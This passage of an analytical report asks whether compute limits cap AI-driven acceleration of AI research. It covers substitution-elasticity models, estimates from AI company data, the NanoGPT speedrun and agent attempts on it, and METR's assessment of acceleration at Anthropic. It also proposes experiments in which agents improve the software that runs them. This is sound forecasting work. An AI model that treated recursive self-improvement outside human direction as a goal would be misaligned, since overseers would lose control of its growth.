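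Multiplying λ by s is right only if compute grew in proportion to the number of researchers over the period used to estimate λ. In that case, the estimate includes the effects of both, and multiplying by s removes exactly the contribution of compute. If the number of researchers grew while compute stayed fixed, the estimate already includes the slowdown from fixed compute, and multiplying by s would count it twice. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, multiplying by s removes too little.

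Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, but their λ comes from author counts in years when compute was growing fast. The number they use therefore does not match their definition, so the correction is still needed.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

The Cobb–Douglas form allows labour to make up for any shortage of compute. With s at 0.5, a millionfold increase in labour raises the research input a thousandfold, even if nobody can run a single extra experiment. A more general formula keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, constant at any chosen value:

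research input = (s × E^ρ + (1−s) × X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The Cobb–Douglas form is the case where σ is 1 and ρ is 0. To find the ceiling, measure both inputs in units that make them equal to 1 at the start, so the research input is also 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and E^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains:

ceiling = (1−s)^(1/ρ)

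With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so research could never go more than 32 times as fast as today. Tom Davidson gives this example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table adds the ceilings for when compute has two-thirds of the weight.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling if compute has two-thirds |
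|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | 0 | None | None |

Davidson equates the pace of progress with research input, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With other values of λ, the ceiling on the pace is 32^λ, or 8 times if λ is 0.6 and 128 times if λ is 1.4.

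A company near the ceiling could move machines from running automated researchers to running experiments. If half of its research compute runs researchers, this can at most double the number of experiments.

Acceleration ends well before research reaches the ceiling, because labour's effective share falls as labour becomes abundant. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, that share drops from 50% to 20% after a thousandfold rise in labour. If λ is three times β, doubling times shrink only while labour's share is above a third. The share falls to a third when labour has grown 32-fold and the research input is only about 4 times its starting level, and doubling times lengthen after that. Close to the ceiling, extra researchers contribute almost nothing while improvements keep getting harder to find, so with a β of 1.01 each doubling takes about twice as long as the last.

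Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the long-run condition for explosive growth at each level of σ. In this report's notation:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be greater than β, as in the simple model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, sλ has to be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

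Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, since it would let a constant staff of humans set off an explosion without any automation.

### Opposite estimates from the same companies

Lacking a better estimate, researchers at Epoch AI first used one from manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of five or six times. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI companies, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on AI companies. Their data run to 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for Google DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 yearly observations, although the periods they list add up to 25.

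| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes staff who do no research |
| Pay | Accounts of DeepMind and the early OpenAI, otherwise job advertisements and salary websites | Many figures are rough estimates |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
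| Research compute | One-third of training compute | The ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates per operation | Nobody outside knows the exact mix of chips |

They assume that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and compute, and that AI systems did none of the research before 2025. Under those assumptions, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay. If σ is 1 and the relative price of compute halves, companies use twice as much compute per employee and still split their budgets between the two in the same way. If σ is above 1, the same price drop raises compute's share of the budget.

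The first specification uses raw research compute as the input and gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when the relative price of compute halves, companies use six times as much compute per employee, and extra researchers can easily replace experiments.

In the second, the input is the number of experiments that a company can run at the scale of its largest models, which Whitfill and Wu calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

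The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to pay, while experiments at the scale of the largest training runs became more expensive, since those runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies were also spending a growing share of their budgets on compute. If research needs raw compute, they were buying much more of something that had become cheap, as one would expect if it could replace staff. If research needs experiments at the largest scale, they were paying more for something they could not do without.

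Neither estimate is solid. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the measured number of large experiments never changes. The second estimate therefore depends on how headcount changed with prices and the size of training runs, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The ratio is also doubtful, because Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. A wrong ratio doesn't matter if it was off by the same factor every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

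Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, experiments at the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences on prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

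They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it. A σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling on what adding researchers can achieve with fixed compute, though a high one of roughly 300 times with equal weights. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with a σ below 1.

The raw-compute version is based on better data. But if it were the right model, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. This is a good reason to doubt the raw-compute version, though it does not show that the version accounting for training-run size is right.

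### Do useful experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Both specifications hold an input constant when hardware is fixed. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects that the formula with constant σ describes a single period, while the question is what happens as improvements accumulate. Better algorithms can let the same machines run more experiments as well as more automated researchers, and Eth and Davidson point out that this has happened in the past.

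Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^δ. If experiments on models of a given capability stay informative, δ is 1, because doubling efficiency halves the compute each experiment needs. If experiments have to match the company's largest training runs, δ is 0, because a better algorithm improves the experiments and the final model equally, and the company can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu make this point, as do Chan and colleagues.

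With the Cobb–Douglas form, the condition for shrinking doubling times becomes

λ × (s + (1−s) × δ) > β

If λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and labour's share s is 0.5, sustained acceleration requires δ to be above 0.44, so each doubling of software has to allow about 36% more useful experiments. If labour's share is only a third, each doubling has to allow about 50% more. With σ below 1, the ceiling rises as experiments need less compute, and the slower-growing input limits growth in the long run, so each doubling has to allow about 65% more experiments. A σ below 1 therefore rules out sustained acceleration only if the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall enough.

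Davidson makes the same point without the algebra, and he gives two answers to the objection that only experiments near the largest scale count. First, researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of experiments the world can run near that scale has fallen considerably over ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

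His second answer is a strong objection to the estimate of σ near zero. If the number of large experiments was constant and extra staff could not replace them, the hiring of the past decade would have contributed nothing, and progress should have slowed as improvements got harder to find. The objection is weaker against a σ of, say, 0.7, because a growing staff could then have made up for part of the shortage. Some measured progress also came from methods that help more at larger scales, which could have hidden a slowdown in research.

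The choice of input affects how we interpret the past as well as what we predict for the future. The table applies three assumptions to Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, using a Cobb–Douglas form with two-thirds of the weight on compute.

| What research needs besides labour | Its past growth | Its growth on fixed hardware | Effective return on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments at the largest scale | None | None | 1.3 |
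| Raw compute | 3.7-fold a year | None | 0.3 |
| Experiments at a given level of capability | 11-fold a year (3.7 from compute × 3 from better software) | In step with software | 0.6 |

In the first row, the past record already includes the slowdown from a constant number of experiments, so it needs no correction. Only this row has a return above 1, and that result depends on σ being 1. If σ is lower, labour's share falls as the number of automated researchers grows, and any acceleration ends. In the third row, experiments that need less compute help in the future, but they also helped in the past, so they account for much of the progress attributed to people in the first row.

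In estimating r, Davidson argued that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. That is in tension with his case for small experiments, but both can be true if automated researchers learn to get much more out of small experiments than people have.

### Learning from small experiments

Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in ever larger models. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute. More research might improve these predictions.

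Whitfill and Wu's model includes the benefit of extrapolating from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of the largest training run is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many. They add that this benefit does not affect the condition for an explosion as long as it stays constant. A one-off improvement speeds up research only once, so to keep doubling times shrinking when experiments have to represent the latest models, researchers would have to extrapolate from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to the largest run.

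By the formulas above, over ten doublings of software (about a thousandfold gain), useful experiments would have to become about 22 times smaller relative to the largest run in the Cobb–Douglas case with equal shares, and about 150 times smaller if σ is below 1. An experiment that now takes 1% of the compute of the largest run would have to shrink to about 0.05% in the first case and about 0.007% in the second.

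The comparison of transformers and LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues provides evidence both for and against relying on small experiments. They detected that the transformer's advantage grows with scale using networks of fewer than 30 million parameters, so a series of small experiments can reveal a benefit that any single one would understate. But their extrapolation to larger scales would be wrong by a factor of about seven or more if the gap between the two architectures' scaling slopes were off by 25%. An error of that size might not matter when choosing between a transformer and an LSTM, but most proposed changes improve performance by only a few percent. Strict filtering of training data may even help small models and harm large ones, in which case researchers relying on a small experiment would choose the wrong method.

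Davidson suggests that abundant researchers could also save compute by thinking of better ideas, designing more informative experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the code. The sceptic in his dialogue replies that these savings run out. If three-quarters of a company's experiments are wasted, perfect choices would make its compute four times as productive, and after that only more compute or experiments that use less of it would help. Meanwhile, the number of experiments needed for each new idea keeps rising. The possible savings depend heavily on how much compute is wasted, which none of these sources measures.

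### Davidson's other reasons for expecting a high ceiling

Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. With equal weights, that range implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation would change it by several orders of magnitude.

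Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ. Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent new ways of working when one input becomes abundant. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could do this in days or weeks. He says labour can in principle replace compute completely, because an unlimited number of AI systems could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He accepts that this is not feasible in practice. It also wouldn't help on fixed hardware, because the AI systems' thinking would use far more compute than the arithmetic.

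Another objection is that the estimates only describe adding workers, while AI systems would also become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. These are only a few people's opinions, but they bear on the form of the model. The formula treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, so talent cannot raise the ceiling. But talent would raise it if better researchers got more out of each experiment.

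Davidson relies more on the implausibility of a low ceiling. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most ten times as fast, and somewhat hard to believe that the limit is 30 times. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His view of the ceiling comes from his own thinking and conversations with AI researchers, so the resulting ρ is not independent evidence about the ceiling. His range for ρ also assumes that compute and researchers have equal weight. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and says the idea deserves more study.

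Finally, he argues that the formula assumes the scarcest input limits research as a whole. There may be several routes to better AI, such as building better tools around existing models or training on data that the models generate, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck.

Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks are unlikely to stop an acceleration early on but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude. He writes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula suggests they matter sooner. The table shows the research input with equal weights.

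| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 7.7 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 18 times | 10 times |
| 100,000 times | 316 times | 66 times | 20 times |

A company that replaced a few thousand researchers with millions of automated ones would already be near the middle row, where the choice of ρ changes the result threefold. Davidson's estimate allows for a serious bottleneck. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

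### Measuring σ directly

Later work has not settled the value of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive. The paper also says it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises as training runs grow. Tadepalli, whose model leaves out experiment compute, notes that such compute could be a strong complement to labour.

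*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes three ways to get better data, from the most expensive to the cheapest:

- A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress.
- It could run the same trial with AI agents in place of people.
- It could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

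The survey answers would give a first indication of σ. Suppose a manager expects 20% more progress from doubling the researchers and 30% more from doubling the compute. Under the Cobb–Douglas form, doubling both should bring 56% more progress, because the two effects multiply. An answer clearly above 56% would suggest that σ is below 1, and one clearly below 56% would suggest that σ is above 1. But managers have experience only with roughly their current mix of researchers and compute.

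The trial with AI agents could test ratios of researchers to compute much further from today's. A company could give one group a thousand times as many agents as another and the same experiment compute, which it could never do with human staff. To find out whether useful experiments have to grow, it would also need to test the resulting ideas in models of several sizes, including some near the largest it can train. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies have enough compute for that. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring those companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Those reports would at least replace the assumed one-third in Whitfill and Wu's data with a real figure.

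## Contests and automated research on fixed hardware

Some public contests fix the machines and the target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI training. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text, the same loss that a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 reached. Entrants can change the model's design, the training method and the code, but not the text.

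### How long each halving took

The time in the project's log, as copied in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.979 minutes a year later. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the fall from about three minutes in July 2025 to 2 minutes 20 seconds in the autumn. In an April review, METR (2026) put the March 2026 record at 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A July study, also by METR (2026), extends the series to 82 records and a 33-fold speed-up by April.

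| Halving | Training time needed | Date reached | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 minutes | 28 May 2024 | – |
| 1 | 22.5 minutes | 11 October 2024 | 136 days |
| 2 | 11.25 minutes | 3 November 2024 | 23 days |
| 3 | 5.63 minutes | 19 November 2024 | 16 days |
| 4 | 2.81 minutes | July to October 2025 | 7 to 11 months |
| 5 | 1.41 minutes | March or April 2026 | 4 to 10 months |

The intervals between halvings shrank in 2024 and then became much longer. The first interval includes almost four months without a new record, so the apparent acceleration that autumn partly reflects when people started competing seriously. The fifth halving was probably a little quicker than the fourth, because progress was slow until September 2025 and then became regular.

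That pick-up may not have lasted. In June 2026, a social-media post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page reported a time of 77.34 seconds, about 10% below the March record. At that pace, the next halving would take roughly one and a half to two years.

### Borrowed ideas and uncounted work

Many of the ideas behind the early progress came from outside the contest. METR's April review sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Directly imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records relied mainly on an idea invented in the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones. In one early record, switching to a new software library cut the training time by 30%. The short intervals between records in 2024 therefore mostly show how quickly entrants could apply existing research.

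The number of entrants also grew. The project had 9 listed contributors in early 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, and 16 by that May. METR counted 38 by April 2026, although ten of them produced 90% of the total speed-up.

Hours worked are a better measure of effort. METR estimated a total of about 1,650 hours by interviewing two leading contributors and asking a language model to judge every record. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain cost about $200 up to January 2025 and about $2,500 afterwards.

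These figures allow two very different estimates of the returns to research. Both assume that λ is 1, so that progress depends only on the total hours worked. METR's estimates imply about 330 hours for the first 14-fold gain and 1,650 hours for the whole 33-fold gain. Fitting the Jones equation to those two points gives a β of about 1.9 and an r of about 0.5. But in the later records alone, METR found that a 1% gain took about as much work when the record was three minutes as when it was one and a half. That implies a β near 0, which would make r extremely high.

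Neither estimate is reliable. The first counts borrowed ideas as the entrants' own work, which makes the later slowdown look like falling returns. The second covers only about one doubling of efficiency, and METR doubts that β would stay near 0 over a wider range. Both also leave out a lot of work. One contributor spent about 500 hours thinking about the speedrun and discussing it with others, and METR did not count those hours towards any record. If such work grew over time, the difficulty of finding improvements rose faster than METR's figures suggest.

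### Faster training with the same number of operations

The contest measures time, so an entrant can win by making the chips work more efficiently without reducing the number of operations. Engineering changes of this kind, such as faster data loading and a new version of a standard attention library, accounted for about 9 of the 28 seconds that *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes to individual improvements. Such gains still free up machines for other work, but they run out as the chips approach their maximum speed.

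Early progress came mostly from better sample efficiency and less from faster processing. By early 2025, training took a fifteenth of the original time and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about a fourteenth as many. Tokens processed per second had therefore risen by only about 10%, although engineering improvements may have offset the slowdown from methods that do more work on each token.

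The distinction between training speed and efficiency measured in operations also matters over longer periods. METR's April review cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a model of this quality became 707 times as fast on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach separately estimated that efficiency measured in operations improved by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, doubling every 16 to 18 months.

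### Cheap experiments and small models

The rules limit the hardware for the final run but not the compute entrants use for experiments beforehand. The two contributors METR interviewed had each used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of compute, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is some evidence that people can make progress with a modest amount of compute for experiments, but METR has no comparable figures for most entrants.

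Experiments also needed less compute as the record improved. A full run took 6 chip-hours at the start and about 0.2 by April 2026, so the same amount of compute allowed about 33 times as many full-scale tests. The fixed target guarantees this benefit. An AI company whose experiments have to grow with its largest models would not get it, so the speedrun is an unusually favourable case for research on fixed compute.

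The improvements do carry over to somewhat larger models, but in two early tests the gains were smaller:

- In January 2025 the methods made a 350-million-parameter model about 12 times as fast to train as its original version. The small model's speed-up at the time was 15-fold.
- In October 2024 they made a 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.5 times cheaper to train to GPT-2's level on a standard test. The small model's speed-up was then about 3.4- to 3.8-fold.

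These comparisons use different baselines, so the drop is only suggestive. Some speedrun inventions have proved useful at much larger scales. Developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters that entrants introduced in the third record. Andrej Karpathy, whose GPT-2 reproduction set the original target, also used many speedrun improvements in his nanochat project. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he says training a model to GPT-2's level now costs about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, though cheaper hardware contributed.

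*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by Gundlach, uses the speedrun contest to study progress at a fixed loss. A small fixed target doesn't capture improvements that depend on larger scale, so the contest may understate progress for companies that already have enough compute to benefit from them.

### Other contests

Other fixed-hardware records show no clear acceleration either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven records of algorithmic progress, including the speedrun. Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year between 2013 and 2026 in tests on one machine, with no sign of acceleration. Gurobi's four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 made its mixed-integer solver only about 1.4 times as fast in total.

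AI systems have helped set records in the speedrun and in a contest to train an image classifier on a single chip. In the image contest, a system from the company Hiverge cut a 2.59-second record by about 23%. METR did not find these contributions exceptionally large by historical standards. AI companies could be making faster progress in private, but the public contests do not show it.

### AI systems in the speedrun

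In mid-2025, AI agents had trouble reproducing what human entrants had already done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 steps in the speedrun into tasks. An agent received the previous record's code and tried to reproduce the next improvement, either without hints or with hints ranging from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Agents using recent reasoning models struggled even with detailed hints. Reproducing a known improvement is easier than discovering one, so this was evidence that those models could not do research autonomously.

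A year later, agents could find small improvements of their own. METR asked six models to improve on a March 2026 record, with access to 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each for experiments and running the model. After rechecking the results, METR found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress.

METR estimates that gains by human contributors cost $2,500 per 1%, so humans would have made larger gains than the agents for $10,000. But that estimate leaves out computing costs, while most agents spent 70 to 90% of their money on experiments. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents cheaper without greatly increasing the speed-up they can reach.

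The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest depended on the exact target, such as stopping as soon as the model first reached the required loss. The maintainer described much of the agents' work as adjusting settings and thought it would be less useful for other models. But GPT-5.5 also found a better way to load data by studying where time was lost.

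A separate speedrun track fixes the model and data and counts the training steps needed to reach a target loss. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The best run reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. When the researchers required new ideas instead of combinations of existing ones, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The successful runs relied heavily on recently published human methods.

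Newer models got further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then reached 2,600.

| Model | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 steps | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 steps | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 81.7% |

This is a large improvement in what AI systems can do on one research task. It does not measure compute efficiency, because each step may take more computation. It also does not show how much more the same agents could discover once they had used the published ideas.

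### Why better scores do not close the loop

Anthropic has reported larger gains on a task in which Claude speeds up code for training a small language model. Its models achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need 4 to 8 hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

The increase from 3-fold to 52-fold is about four doublings in eleven months, but it compares different models working on the same task. The later model did not start from code that the earlier one had already optimised, so we cannot infer from its score whether the next doubling took more or less work than the last. The human comparison has a similar limit, because people could achieve more than 4-fold if they had longer than a working day.

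Anthropic's researchers also used growing amounts of compute to develop the models that scored better, so the scores alone do not show what made those models better. Faster code for a small test model does not by itself make Claude more capable or cheaper to run. AI research forms a closed loop only if the improvements that AI systems find increase the amount or quality of research the next systems can do.

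AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses the company's Gemini models to propose and improve programs, has saved computation in training those same models. DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. Judging from these figures, the operation took only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that.

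OpenAI has reported a larger gain in the efficiency of running models, which METR also cites. GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored training for a component that predicts upcoming tokens, and the resulting improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The same hardware could then run about 15% more automated researchers of the same kind. However, this single improvement does not show that the extra researchers would find the next one sooner.

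### Testing the loop directly

A direct experiment could build on the trial with AI agents proposed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It would use one AI model and a training program that the model had not seen. Researchers would give each group 1, 10 or 100 copies of the model and 1, 10 or 100 units of experiment compute. They would run every combination several times because research results vary by luck. All groups would have the same deadline, and the researchers would record any human help.

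Suppose ten times as many agents doubled the gain when compute for experiments was plentiful but added almost nothing when it was scarce. Then running more agents on fixed hardware would not help much.

The researchers would then compare each group's methods with the original ones in models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger, without letting the agents adjust the methods again. Even a large speed-up would be of little use to an AI company if it disappeared at the next model size.

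One group would work on the software that runs the agents and could use any efficiency gains to run more agents on the same machines. A comparison group would make improvements from the same starting point but keep the number of agents constant. Neither group could add hardware, and both would have the same amount of compute for experiments.

The comparison group would show how quickly improvements get harder to find, and the difference between the groups would show how much the extra agents help. With a β of about 1, each doubling in the comparison group would take about twice as long as the last. In the earlier worked example, three doublings with feedback took 10.6 months with an r of 1.39 and 15.6 months with an r of 0.8. Repeated trials might be able to detect a gap of that size in the group with feedback.

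This version tests only whether more copies can sustain progress. Testing whether better models can do so would require the agents to improve the training of their successors, which would then take over the research on the same machines. That would be much more expensive, and each round would have to include the time to train the new model.

The main obstacle may be achieving even one doubling. At METR's estimated human cost, doubling the speed of the current NanoGPT record would take about $170,000 of work. The agents METR tested improved the record by only 1 to 1.5% before their budgets ran out. Starting with inefficient code would make a doubling easier, but the agents could then achieve it by applying known methods, as the speedrun's early entrants did.

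## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have stronger models than the ones METR tested on the speedrun, and they use them on much larger problems with people directing the work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much difference this makes. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clearly defined goal. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

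### What METR saw and measured

METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could examine. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

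Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found especially informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a post that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders can assess the main measurement but have to trust METR on much of the rest. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, so its expectations probably do not explain the finding.

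The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index, as it does to the capability score of Ho and colleagues, then the doubling time of effective compute has fallen by almost half.

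Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would explain the gap. If the earlier scores did understate its progress, part of the 1.9 comes from a baseline that was too low.

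The index also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. This is a serious gap for research, because the choice of a good question is hard to grade.

Anthropic's figures had been lower. In a public report in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already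 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The estimate rose when METR added those models, which suggests that they lie above the earlier trend. But the rise is weak evidence that the pace is still increasing, because the estimates share most of their data. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

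### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is uncertain. It says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, an 80% share means AI contributed about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old level.

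Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is double what staff reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

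A 12-fold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose progress depends on labour and experiment compute in the Cobb–Douglas form, with a third of the weight on labour and λ equal to 1. Twelve times as much labour then makes progress 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as fast. The earlier sixfold gain gives a factor of about 1.8. Reported productivity doubled between the two polls, but the pace of research would have risen by only about 26%.

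The larger problem is that people judge their own speed badly. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

Newer tools seem to have turned the slowdown into a speedup. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the experiment missed some of the people and tasks that benefit most. METR's *Featured Research* includes a later survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR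 also lists reasons to doubt the size of that effect.

Code output gives another way to estimate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

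An eightfold increase in code could roughly explain a factor of 2. If coding has a third of the weight in a researcher's output, and the other tasks stay as productive as before, total output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2. But this holds only if each line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same function, the useful gain in code is only fourfold and total output rises by about 60%.

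None of these measures is strong enough to confirm METR's 80% figure. Together, they make it unlikely that AI contributes nothing and show why a company-wide gain of 12 times is implausible.

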